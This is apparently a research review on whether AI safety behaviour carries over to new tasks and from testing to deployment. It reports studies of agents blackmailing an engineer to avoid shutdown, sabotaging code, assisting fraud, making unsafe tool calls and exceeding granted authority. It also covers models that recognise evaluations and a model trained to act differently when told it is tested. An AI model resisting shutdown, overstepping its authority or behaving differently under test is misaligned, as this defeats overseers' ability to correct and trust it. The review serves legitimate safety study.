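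Her third objection is that a wrong goal is often hard to tell from a lost skill. A model that has learned to look for rulers will be bad at finding cancer, which could be described as a wrong goal or a lost skill. The later evidence is stronger on this point. Mishra and colleagues' models often solved a problem and then chose the wrong option, which is difficult to describe as an inability to do maths. Barzdukas and colleagues ruled out a difference in difficulty by using identical questions, though only in a model they had built to fail.

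Hadshar adds that developers are unlikely to deploy a system whose goal is badly wrong, because it would perform badly. This is reassuring only if developers test the system on cases where the intended goal and the wrong one would lead to different behavior. Llama 3.1-8B would probably have scored very well on a test that, like its training data, always put the correct answer first.

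## Experiments on whether safe behaviour reaches new tasks

Yang and colleagues found that accuracy carried over to new hospitals more consistently than fairness did. If safety and skill are related in the same way, an agent could stay competent on new tasks while becoming less safe. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) tested a similar possibility by training agents to copy a teacher that either did its tasks safely or ignored safety. The agents copied both kinds of teacher about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks they copied the safe teacher much less accurately.

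### Copying a safe teacher

One agent was a small neural network that flew a simulated quadcopter to a target position, and each target was a separate task. Slutzky and colleagues used two safe teachers for this agent. One avoided a fixed set of danger zones, and the other had learned to cope with forces that pushed the quadcopter off course in the most harmful way possible.

In another experiment, a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, did office tasks, such as creating a customer's account, in a simulated web browser. Its teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without safety requirements in the prompt. One requirement was to warn the user about an invalid email address before continuing.

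The researchers measured how far the agent's actions were from the teacher's when both received the same input. The two experiments use different scales.

| Agent | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | avoids danger zones | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter | copes with disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Quadcopter | ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Language model | follows safety requirements | 16.5 | 25.9 |
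| Language model | ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The language model's results look most like the pattern in the hospitals. Its error rose by only 7% on new tasks when the teacher ignored safety, but by 57% when the teacher was safe. The quadcopter copied every teacher badly on new tasks. Even with the teacher that ignored safety, its error was 75 times its training error.

These errors are not a direct measure of safety, such as how often the quadcopter entered a danger zone. Slutzky and colleagues also compared agents that had learned from different teachers, whereas Yang and colleagues compared the accuracy and fairness of the same models. An agent that copied the safe teacher badly may have failed at the task as well as at safety. So the experiments show that a safe way of doing tasks can be harder to carry over to new tasks, but not that an agent keeps its skill while losing its safety.

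Underspecification doesn't explain this result well, because the agents were trained on safe behaviour and learned it on the training tasks. A simpler explanation is that the safety requirements made the teacher's behaviour more complicated. If so, a complicated requirement unrelated to safety might have the same effect, and a simple safety requirement might carry over well to new tasks.

### A theorem about safe control

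Slutzky and colleagues proved a version of this explanation for a simple control problem. A system's state is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, which changes at each step:

next state = A × state + B × action + D × disturbance.

A, B, D and R are fixed matrices, and R sets the penalty for acting. A task is another matrix, Q, which sets the penalty for each kind of deviation from zero. For each task, one rule for choosing actions is best when the disturbances are random, and another, the safe rule, is best when they are as harmful as possible within a limit.

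The theorem concerns how fast each rule changes as the task changes. This is measured by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in the rule to change in the task. Suppose an agent has perfectly learned the best rule for one task and reuses it on a task 0.1 away. The rule is off by at most 0.2 if the constant is 2, and by at most 2 if the constant is 20. A higher constant therefore tends to make new tasks harder, however well the agent does on the old ones.

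The theorem states that

safe constant ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) × ordinary constant.

Here ‖A‖ measures how much of the state can persist from one step to the next, ‖B‖ how strongly actions can affect it, and ‖R⁻¹‖ how lightly actions can be penalised. The factor α is at most 1, and reaches 1 when all three are greatest in the same direction. If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are all 1, the multiplier is 1/(6‖A‖). When ‖A‖ is 0.05, this is 3.3, so the safe rule's constant is at least 3.3 times the ordinary one. When ‖A‖ is 0.25, it is 0.67, which is below 1, so the theorem doesn't establish that the safe rule changes faster than the ordinary one.

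The multiplier grows without limit as ‖A‖ approaches zero. Disturbances then die out by themselves, so the best ordinary rule for any task is to do almost nothing, which is easy to learn.

The proof relies on three assumptions.

- The system settles quickly without any control. In the example, ‖A‖ would have to be below about 0.26.
- A, B and D are symmetric, and they and R give the same result in whatever order they are multiplied. This lets the researchers split some tasks into separate problems with one number each.
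- In at least one of the directions that determine α, the state persists to some extent and disturbances affect it.

In simulations, the safe rule's estimated constant was consistently higher than the ordinary rule's, even when these assumptions failed or the multiplier was below 1. In a larger version of the problem, agents that had learned the training tasks perfectly had an average error on new tasks of 1,266 with the safe rule and 14 with the ordinary rule.

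Slutzky and colleagues list several limits. The theorem covers disturbances but not danger zones. Penalties can vary between tasks, but the cost of acting must stay the same. The theorem also assumes unlimited training data and relies on other research to connect the Lipschitz constant with performance on new tasks. Both the theory and the experiments cover only agents that learn by imitation. The result makes it plausible that safety is sometimes inherently harder to transfer than skill, but it can't show how often this happens with language models.

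### From refusing in chat to acting

Developers have trained many language models to refuse harmful requests in chat. An agent built on such a model can also use tools, which are functions for tasks such as searching records or sending money. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that good behaviour in chat is little reason to expect good behaviour from the agent. The agent receives long streams of mixed information instead of a short description. It can take many more actions, it reacts to their results, and it runs inside software that gives it a memory and prompts it to plan.

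Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who gave a misaligned model standard training on human preferences. The model then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks, so a developer who tested it only in chat would have thought the training had worked. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence for such differences preliminary, because it is unclear how large they generally are.

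Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and a version with tools, and tested five open models on them. Fixed rules flagged unsafe tool calls, such as one that filled in an approval field with "skip_approval". With tools, Qwen3-14B made an unsafe call on 52% of the requests it refused in chat. The rate was 29% for Mistral 7B, 23% for Llama 3.1 70B, 13% for Gemma 3 27B and 10% for Command R 7B.

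Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low figure is less reassuring than it looks. Safety reminders in the prompt helped some models much more than others, cutting the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. The versions with tools also named particular tools, so some of the difference between them and the versions without tools may come from the wording.

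The models' activations partly explain the failures. Gupta and colleagues found a direction in each model's activations that distinguished harmful from harmless chat requests. In four of the five models, activations along this direction were weaker when tools were available, and in all five, weaker activations predicted unsafe calls. But restoring the activations to their level in chat prevented only some of the unsafe calls, from 13% to 90% depending on the model. This mostly stopped the model from calling any tool, rather than leading it to make a safer call.

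A model can make a forbidden tool call and then refuse the request in its final message of the same conversation. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Even with extra safety instructions in the prompt, this happened in 219 cases, roughly 4% or 5% of the runs with those instructions.

Some of these cases may be milder than they sound. Cartagena and Teixeira judged whether a model refused by its last message, after all the tool calls, and in most domains they counted any call to a tool that held sensitive data as forbidden. A model that exceeded its authority by looking up the records, but then declined to reveal them, would therefore count as a failure.

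### Correcting one failure in different ways

Anthropic's work on one known failure suggests that the choice of training data strongly affects whether safe behaviour carries over to new tasks. In an earlier test, models acting as agents in fictional companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to a gap in the safety training of the Claude 4 models. Nearly all of that training was chat without tools, which had been enough for models that people mainly used for chat.

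The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the test. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included thoughtful ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and more data lowered it to about 1%.

Training on a different dataset produced a similar improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text. In these conversations, the user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. The model trained on them also did better in a broader automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios similar to the test, by contrast, did not reduce misbehaviour on the held-out audit measures.

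That training made the original test less informative, much as the correction in the intensive-care study did. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that the training data caused the difference.

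Adding descriptions of tools to existing chat training conversations also substantially reduced misbehaviour in the agentic tests, even though the tools were no use for the user's request. Part of the failure may therefore have come from how unfamiliar tools were in safety training, a problem developers can fix fairly easily.

Removing one failure doesn't remove the others. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more failures in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. These case studies show that such failures still occur, but not how common they are.

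### Chat training that improved agents

*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the strongest evidence that safety can transfer. The team trained Qwen 3.6-27B only on single-turn chat questions and answers, then tested it as an agent that used tools over many steps.

The model produced its own training data from a written specification of how it should behave, which covered safety, ethics and helpfulness. It wrote pairs of dilemmas that differed in one important fact, such as whether an agent had permission to act, along with criteria for grading the answers. It then answered each question 16 times with access to the specification. The researchers used the model itself as the judge to select the best answer that fully met the specification. They then trained the model on the selected answers and the reasoning behind them. The largest training set had more than 14,000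 questions.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harm score on harmful requests with tools | 22.6 | 14.8 |
| Score on harmless tasks with the same tools | 76.6 | 76.7 |
| Rate of blackmail, leaks or murder in three scenarios | 79.1% | 3.8% |
| Rate of power-seeking responses | 56.6% | 19.7% |

Safety improved while skill on harmless tasks stayed the same. Blackmail and similar acts nearly disappeared, but the harm score fell by only about a third. Other methods based on the same specification also reduced misbehaviour in the three scenarios. One of them, a version of Deliberative Alignment, lowered the misbehaviour rate to 11.6%.

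Reasoning seems to have been important. With reasoning turned off, the trained model misbehaved in 38.4% of runs in the three scenarios, and the original model in 84.0%. This suggests one way to reconcile *SIGMA* with the results of Slutzky and colleagues. A model that works out the safe action from a general principle may not need to have seen a similar task, while one that copies actions has to guess between the tasks it knows. But this explanation is untested, because the language model in *SIGMA* was also about 27 times as large and the two studies measured different things.

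The tests may also overstate the transfer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation awareness could affect their results. Qwen 3.6 may have encountered the blackmail scenarios in its original training data, because Anthropic had published them in 2025. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose initial training ended before the scenarios were public. Zhang and colleagues also chose the kinds of threat that the model based its dilemmas on. The move from chat to tools changed the format substantially, but it may have changed the kinds of misbehaviour less.

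*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a similar effect from reinforcement learning. Rewarding a model for beneficial behaviour in realistic situations broadly improved its results across a set of more than 50 alignment, safety and benefit evaluations outside the training distribution. The trained model was also harder to steer toward harmful behaviour with prompts.

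### Safety after further training

A developer may also train a model for safety and then for something else. Earlier research on chat models found that even harmless further training can weaken safety. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, expected the same for agents but found that most of the safety improvement remained after further training.

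The experiment used 144 simulated tasks in which the request was usually legitimate but careless action could do harm. In one task, Qwen 2.5 7B was asked to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but wasn't told the new dose. Before safety training, it guessed a dose and entered it in her record. After safety training, it asked what the new dose should be.

Plaut trained four models on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half. He measured how much safety survived later training for helpfulness as

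persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help),

where each S is an average safety score from 0 to 3, after both rounds of training, after helpfulness training only, or after safety training only. If the scores were 2.3, 1.3 and 2.5, for example, persistence would be 1.0/1.2, or 83%. The actual average was 84%, and individual models ranged from 64% to 105%. In the opposite order, safety training erased nearly all the gains in helpfulness.

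The result also shows that safe behaviour can carry over to tasks a model was not trained on, although the new tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks. Asking before acting is a fairly simple policy that suits many tasks, which may be why it carried over when the quadcopter's more complicated manoeuvres did not.

The same study contains evidence against safe behaviour transferring from chat to agents. Plaut tested 19 open models before training any of them further, and all scored poorly on safety, between 1.2 and 1.8 by one evaluator's ratings. All typically acted at the first opportunity without gathering information. The four he later trained had already received safety training from their developers, but it evidently did not prepare them for these tasks.

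Safer models were usually less helpful, even when Plaut trained for both at once. He tested only one training method on one collection of tasks, with models much less capable than the best available. He also could not rule out that his helpfulness training was ineffective, in which case it would have been a weak test of whether safety persists.

### Safety as a relation between an action and its authority

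Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that training models to refuse is the wrong way to make agents safe. Instructions for building a weapon are harmful whoever asks for them, so a model can learn to recognise them. Deleting an account is harmful only if the user did not authorise it. In their notation, an action a stays within its authority if

auth(a) ⊆ A,

where auth(a) is the authority the action uses and A is what the user granted. Suppose a user lets an agent read one folder, and the agent finds the right file with a tool that opens the whole account. It has done the task and had nothing to refuse, so a test that scores only refusals would give it full marks.

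A fairness gap depends on both the model and the population. Similarly, an agent's rate of overreach depends on what its users allow, so it can change while the agent's behaviour stays the same. Suppose an agent uses the account-wide tool in 30% of tasks, whether or not the user allows it. If 90% of users in testing allow it, the agent exceeds its authority in 0.3 × 10%, or 3%, of tasks. If only 20% of users in deployment allow it, the rate is 0.3 × 80%, or 24%.

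Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to recommend insulin and meals to simulated people with diabetes. The agents could not observe how sensitive a patient was to insulin, so the same dose could be right for one patient and dangerous for another. Agents that met the safety limits on their training patients often violated them on new ones, across eight training methods, three kinds of diabetes and three age groups. This result is close to a fairness failure, but it doesn't show that safety transfers worse than skill, because keeping blood sugar in a healthy range is both the task and the safety requirement.

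If someone has written down what the user allows, a developer can use software to check that each action is authorised before it happens. Fairness can't be checked this way, because no single decision can reveal a fairness gap. Li and Zhao therefore want the user's limits enforced outside the model, at the point where it calls a tool. Cartagena and Teixeira found that such enforcement reduced leaks of personal information in all six models they tested, although the models attempted forbidden calls just as often.

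One of Li and Zhao's two testable claims is that safety training can make a model less safe. They cite an experiment in which a model trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents still followed them in 78% of attacks that avoided the usual warning signs. In the example they describe, the original model refused. *SIGMA* reports a milder case, in which the harm score rose from 22.6 to 26.7 when Zhang and colleagues rewarded only agreement with the specification.

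They also claim that no training on inputs and outputs can make actions safe, because the input doesn't contain the user's intent or the authority granted. This is true in some cases. If two users type the same request but have granted different authority, the request alone doesn't determine which action is allowed.

But the claim seems too broad. A prompt can specify what the user allows, as the paired dilemmas in *SIGMA* did, and a model can ask when it doesn't know, as Plaut's safety-trained model did. OpenAI also tested whether its models go beyond the target they are authorised to work on when they face difficult or impossible tasks. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. This is one test, which OpenAI designed in response to a known incident, but it suggests that models can learn restraint in at least some settings.

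A related difficulty with external enforcement is that someone has to specify what an agent is authorized to do in open-ended tasks, which Li and Zhao list as an open problem. One of Plaut's simulated users asks an agent to delete files because the disk is almost full. The user obviously wants to keep the important ones but has not said which those are, so a program that checks each deletion would have no list to check it against.

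## Proofs and findings about what behavioural tests can establish

When no program can check each of a system's actions against a list of what the user allows, the developer has to estimate from tests how often the system will go wrong. Statistics limits what she can conclude from those tests, even if the system behaves the same whether or not it is being tested.

### Clean tests and the failure rate

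If a developer draws n inputs independently from some distribution and the system fails on none of them, she can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on that distribution is below about 3/n. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. A system with failure rate p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would pass every test less than 5% of the time, not that this system has a 95% chance of being safe. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note on medical statistics, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

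*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. A clean run on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 such prompts, gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful responses. But a model that responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts would still have a clean run 59% of the time. A developer who initially thought rates of 0.1% and 0.05% were equally likely should be only 56% confident in the lower one after a clean run. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, she should be 93% confident. A benchmark of this size can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

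These figures depend on the prompts being independent, but many benchmarks contain families of prompts built from one template. If each family has 25 prompts and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, then by Kaur's approximation 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 2%.

The bound also covers only the distribution that the developer tested. If no input is more than c times as likely in deployment as in testing, the failure rate can be at most c times as high, so the bound becomes 3c/n. In an earlier example, rare inputs went from 1% of cases to 20%, so c was 20. A thousand tests without a failure would then bound the deployment failure rate at only 6%, and the developer would need 20,000 to bring the bound back to 0.3%.

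If some deployment inputs had no chance of appearing in the tests, c is infinite and there is no bound, because the system might fail on all of them. Any finite test omits most possible inputs, but this problem arises only for inputs that the sampling procedure could not have produced. If the developer knows that these inputs make up at most 2% of deployment, she can add 2 percentage points to the bound for the rest.

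Even very large samples exclude some inputs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, all from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and none with file attachments. The sample therefore puts no bound on the failure rate for requests with attachments, unless we assume that failures are about as common there as elsewhere.

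Like the limits in the fairness bounds, c can't be measured from test data alone. Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The distributions therefore differ, but a similarity score can't be converted into c. Harmful requests are also a small part of ordinary traffic, so the benchmarks could differ from most queries and still resemble real attacks.

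*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to guarantee a limit on c, which is to draw a fixed share of the tests from deployment. If a fifth of the tests come from there, no input can be more than five times as likely in deployment as in testing. This requires access to the deployment distribution, which a developer might have when replacing an old model but not when entering a new market.

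Their main result is an upper bound on the chance that the next session will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The bound stays valid even if the developer checks it after every session and stops when she likes the answer. The rule of three lacks this guarantee, because someone who restarts the count after each failure will eventually get a run of any length without failures by luck. In trials that resampled real coding sessions, with 538 kinds of failure, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind was below 10%.

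Searching for failures can be much more efficient than sampling prompts. Kaur gives a hypothetical red-teaming campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. Starting from even odds, a developer should be 90% confident that a system is acceptable after one such campaign finds nothing. If unsafe systems cause harm on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%, a fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence. But the developer would have to measure the campaign's 90% success rate on a system known to be unsafe, and that rate would be too high for a system that behaves better when it recognises a test.

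### Tests of many requirements

All these methods treat the test as a sample from one distribution. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) instead propose sampling many requirements. They call their framework Aligned-PAC, after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of how many examples a learner needs.

They start from the idea that nobody can express everything they want from a system as a single score, but people can write down many specific requirements. Each requirement has three parts:

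- a loss, which measures how badly the system did on an example
- a distribution of examples
- a threshold, which is the highest acceptable average loss.

For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit how far it departs from human driving on ordinary roads, and another might limit collisions in dangerous situations. Imitating people more closely than the first requires can't make up for failing the second. The developer trains the system on some requirements and tests it on others from the same population.

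To measure the difference, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua take the amount by which the average loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't, and square it. They average this over the whole population of requirements and subtract the average over the training requirements. Their first theorem states that a developer can estimate this "mis-alignment gap" to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, by using

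N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² fresh requirements, with k = 1/ε examples of each,

where both numbers are rounded up. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, N is 8 × 4.38 / 0.01, or 3,506, and k is 10. Checking the training requirements takes as many examples again, for a total of 70,120.

An error of 0.1 is larger than it looks because the violations are squared. If the losses are error rates, a system that exceeds the limit by 30 percentage points on every requirement has an average squared violation of only 0.09, so the estimate might not distinguish it from one that meets every requirement. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 350,000 requirements with this method. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua found a method that needs fewer examples, but they prove that in the worst case the number of requirements must grow in proportion to 1/ε².

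A developer who only wants to know whether serious violations are uncommon can get a certificate with less testing. She tests 60 fresh requirements with 35 examples each and accepts the system only if it passes them all. A system that violates more than 10% of requirements by more than 0.1 would pass at most 5% of the time. This is the rule of three applied to requirements instead of inputs. If she could measure each average loss exactly, about 30 requirements would be enough. With 35 examples per requirement, she detects a violation larger than 0.1 at least half the time, so she needs twice as many requirements.

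The fairness studies can be compared with this standard by treating each hospital as a requirement. A fairness gap can be written as an average over pairs of patients, one from each group, though not as an average over single patients. For each pair, the loss is 1 if the model is wrong only about the first patient, 0 if it is wrong only about the second, and ½ otherwise. The average loss is then ½ plus half the gap.

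Even the certificate that needs fewer hospitals would take 60, while Yang and colleagues had five outside collections of X-rays and Schrouff and colleagues tested their skin model on two. If a model met a fairness limit in five randomly chosen hospitals, and researchers measured every gap perfectly, it could still exceed the limit in as many as 45% of all hospitals, at 95% confidence. Adding patients from the same five hospitals would not lower that figure. The studies were still large enough to show that fairness can fail to transfer, because a failure at one hospital is enough to show it.

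Distribution shift can also occur between the requirements tested and those that apply in deployment. If all 60 hospitals are teaching hospitals, passing provides no evidence about rural clinics. If no kind of hospital is more than c times as common in deployment as in the sample, the 10% in the certificate becomes 10c%. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that all their guarantees depend on the chosen population of requirements, and that many near-duplicate requirements could leave important aspects of a task untested.

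Choosing the population is harder for a language model than for a medical model, because someone can list existing hospitals but has to invent the requirements for a general-purpose assistant. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose these requirements, though the agent might have the same blind spots as the system being tested.

The system must also stay fixed during validation. A developer who changes it in response to the results needs new requirements or an analysis that accounts for the changes. This helps explain why training Claude on scenarios similar to the blackmail test made a good score on that test less informative.

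The framework doesn't solve these problems, but it is useful because it takes into account the number of settings as well as the number of examples. It does not yet show how many requirements a system must be trained on before success extends to new ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove, under strong assumptions, that giving more weight to requirements the system is failing can produce a combination of models that meets every training requirement, but they leave open whether this success extends to unseen requirements.

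### When a model can tell tests from use

Every guarantee so far assumes that a system responds to a given input the same way whether or not it is being tested. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) asks what a developer can infer when that isn't true. The main theorem makes three assumptions.

- The evaluator observes behaviour only in a finite set of interactions.
- The system's behaviour can depend on a signal correlated with being tested, such as the format of a prompt.
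- Two possible systems, one aligned and one not, behave identically in the interactions observed but differently elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no behavioural test confined to those interactions can determine which of the two systems the developer has.

The first assumption is true of any real test. The third is close to the conclusion itself, since no analysis can distinguish two systems whose observed behaviour is identical. The proof doesn't need the second assumption. The coin-seeking and right-running agents in CoinRun could pass the same test without any information about whether they were being tested.

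The ability to recognise tests matters because it makes random sampling unreliable. Suppose a developer draws test cases at random from deployment, and the system cannot distinguish them from real use. If it misbehaves in 5% of real cases, it will misbehave in about 5% of tests. She can't identify the system completely, but she can bound its failure rate, which may be all she needs. If the system can always distinguish tests from real use, its failure rate in tests may be unrelated to its failure rate in use. In terms of the earlier bound, the signal that reveals a test is part of the input, so no input occurs in both settings and c is infinite.

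Santos-Grueiro also proves a limit on how much behaviour can change:

difference in behaviour ≤ √(2I),

where I is the amount of information that everything the system observes carries about whether it is in a test. If tests and real use are equally common, I ranges from 0 to about 0.69 in natural units. When I is 0.02, the rate of any behaviour can differ by at most 20 percentage points between tests and use. When I is above 0.5, the limit is over 100 points and rules out nothing. To keep the difference below 1 point, I would have to be at most 0.00005. A developer also can't confirm that I is this low by failing to find a difference, because the system might use a cue that she missed.

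A simulation shows that even a large test may not distinguish a safe agent from an unsafe one. Agents crossed a bridge over lava on a small grid. The bridge always had guardrails in the tests, but only half the time in deployment. One agent always took the safe path, while the other took a risky shortcut when there were few guardrails. Across 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

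The shortcut agent had its own objective, to use as few steps as possible. Santos-Grueiro describes a third agent that simply needs guardrails to navigate and fails without them. The theorem covers both kinds of dependence on the signal, so it would also apply to a medical model that relies on a feature of one hospital's scanner.

The main question is whether ordinary training produces the kind of system the third assumption describes. To show that such systems can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to give one harmless label when its prompt announced an evaluation and another when it announced deployment. The model did this perfectly on new requests, but when the announcements were reworded, it gave the intended label only 15.9% of the time and no valid label in two thirds of cases.

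Santos-Grueiro argues that a preference for simple solutions can't be relied on to rule out such behaviour, because about 1,500 examples and standard fine-tuning were enough to produce it. But those examples directly taught the model to switch, so they don't show that a model would learn to switch from training that never rewarded it. The failures on reworded prompts also suggest that the model had learned something closely tied to particular words. Like the theorems about goal misgeneralization, this result shows that the failure is possible, not that it is likely.

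### Measurements of evaluation awareness

There is better evidence that models can recognise tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the growing difficulty of reliable pre-release testing as a notable development since January 2025. It reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment.

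In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model scored highest. Newer models have since come out, so these figures may understate what the best models can do now.

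An AUROC of 0.89 implies that, at some cutoff, a model correctly flags tests at a rate at least 53 percentage points higher than the rate at which it mistakes real transcripts for tests. A model that used this information could in principle misbehave 53 percentage points more often in use than in tests, but the study did not examine whether any model acts on it.

The scores also depend on how the researchers built the test. Chats made up a larger share of the evaluation transcripts than of the real ones, so a rule that called every chat a test would have scored about 0.60. Which model wrote a real transcript explained 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. In a comparison of six models, all six rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The wording of the questions mattered too, and using a fixed set of questions lowered some models' scores by up to 0.08. The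 public transcripts of real use probably don't match any one company's traffic.

Asking a model whether a conversation is a test may also make it more suspicious. *EvalDetectBench* therefore treats its result as an upper estimate of how well models recognise tests unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which the paper did not test. Counting how often a model mentions being tested in its reasoning gives a lower estimate, because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

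Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple predictor could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts using the activations of each of the six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. As with the hiring and mortgage models, information can be present inside a model without affecting what it does. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

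More realistic tests may help only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes cues in a test's environment from cues in the task itself. Developers can make a simulated computer system more realistic, but many of the risks the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models. A well-informed model could reasonably suspect that such a task is a test, however realistic it looks. Samples of current traffic can't solve this problem because they contain few or no such tasks.

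A model that recognises a test might behave better because it is being tested, or worse because it infers that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. A developer who knows only that the model recognised the test can't tell in which direction to correct the result.

### Why auditing a classifier is easier

A diagnostic classifier may detect differences between hospitals, but it behaves the same way whether or not it is being audited, because an audit changes neither the model nor the patient's X-ray. If a hospital draws a fresh random sample of its own patients, labels them correctly and finds a small fairness gap, that is good evidence that the gap is small at that hospital for as long as its patients and equipment stay the same.

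The same remedy may fail for a language model. A developer could sample requests from the right users and still get a misleading result if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. She would need both a representative sample and some reason to think that testing doesn't change the model's behaviour. Fairness research offers much help with sampling but very little with ruling out an effect of testing.

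The medical failures are therefore useful partly because strategic behaviour can't explain them. They show that a system with no aims and no concept of a test can still pass one and then fail under new conditions. Because these systems don't behave strategically, their failures can't show how much strategic behaviour would add to the problem. They also don't set a minimum for the problem in language models, whose broader training data may make ordinary failures of transfer less common.

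The hiring experiments are harder to classify. Karvonen and Marks's simple prompts look much like a bias test, and the models may have shown less bias on them because they recognised the test. Alternatively, few decisions may have been close enough for a name to matter. The gaps in interview rates would look the same in either case. To separate the explanations, researchers could keep the resumes, company description and hiring standard fixed and vary only the signs that the prompt is a test.

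## Methods of assurance when deployment differs from testing

Removing the signs that a system is being tested addresses only one difference between testing and deployment, since users, tasks and equipment can also differ. Developers who can't make the two settings match can claim less, test under the changes they expect, correct for a shift they can measure, or keep checking after release.

### Limiting the claim

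Companies that build automated vehicles usually specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which they intend a system to work safely. It might include certain roads, speeds and kinds of weather. According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), several regulatory frameworks now rely on the idea.

A limit on operating conditions keeps a safety claim within what the tests support. Enforcing the limit also keeps the system out of untested conditions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes enforcing such a limit for agents built on language models. In one of its examples, a robot can physically cross a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy bars it from the corridor at certain hours. If the robot leaves its permitted domain, every later guarantee lapses,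 however capable the robot is.

A limit of this kind would have prevented one of the fairness failures. The skin-condition model did have only a small age gap among patients of one US teledermatology service, and a claim restricted to them would not have covered Colombia. But a limit protects people only if it includes the condition that matters. A claim limited to "adult intensive-care patients at this Boston hospital" would still have covered the heart units, where the fairness correction backfired. The researchers suspected that this happened because of patients' reasons for admission, a condition a developer might not have thought to list.

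A claim also has to match what the data measure. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how people misread public data on automated driving. California collected reports of how often companies' test vehicles disengaged from automated driving. The companies chose their own routes, so a low disengagement rate may reflect easy roads. Federal crash reports don't include the miles driven, so a company with more vehicles may report more crashes even if its system is safer.

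A study of Waymo's vehicles compared their crashes over 7.14 million miles with benchmarks for human drivers, but the comparison depends on matching the places and conditions in which each drove. That distance is also far too short to estimate the rate of fatal crashes. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a system with the same rate would have a 93% chance of driving 7.14 million miles without one.

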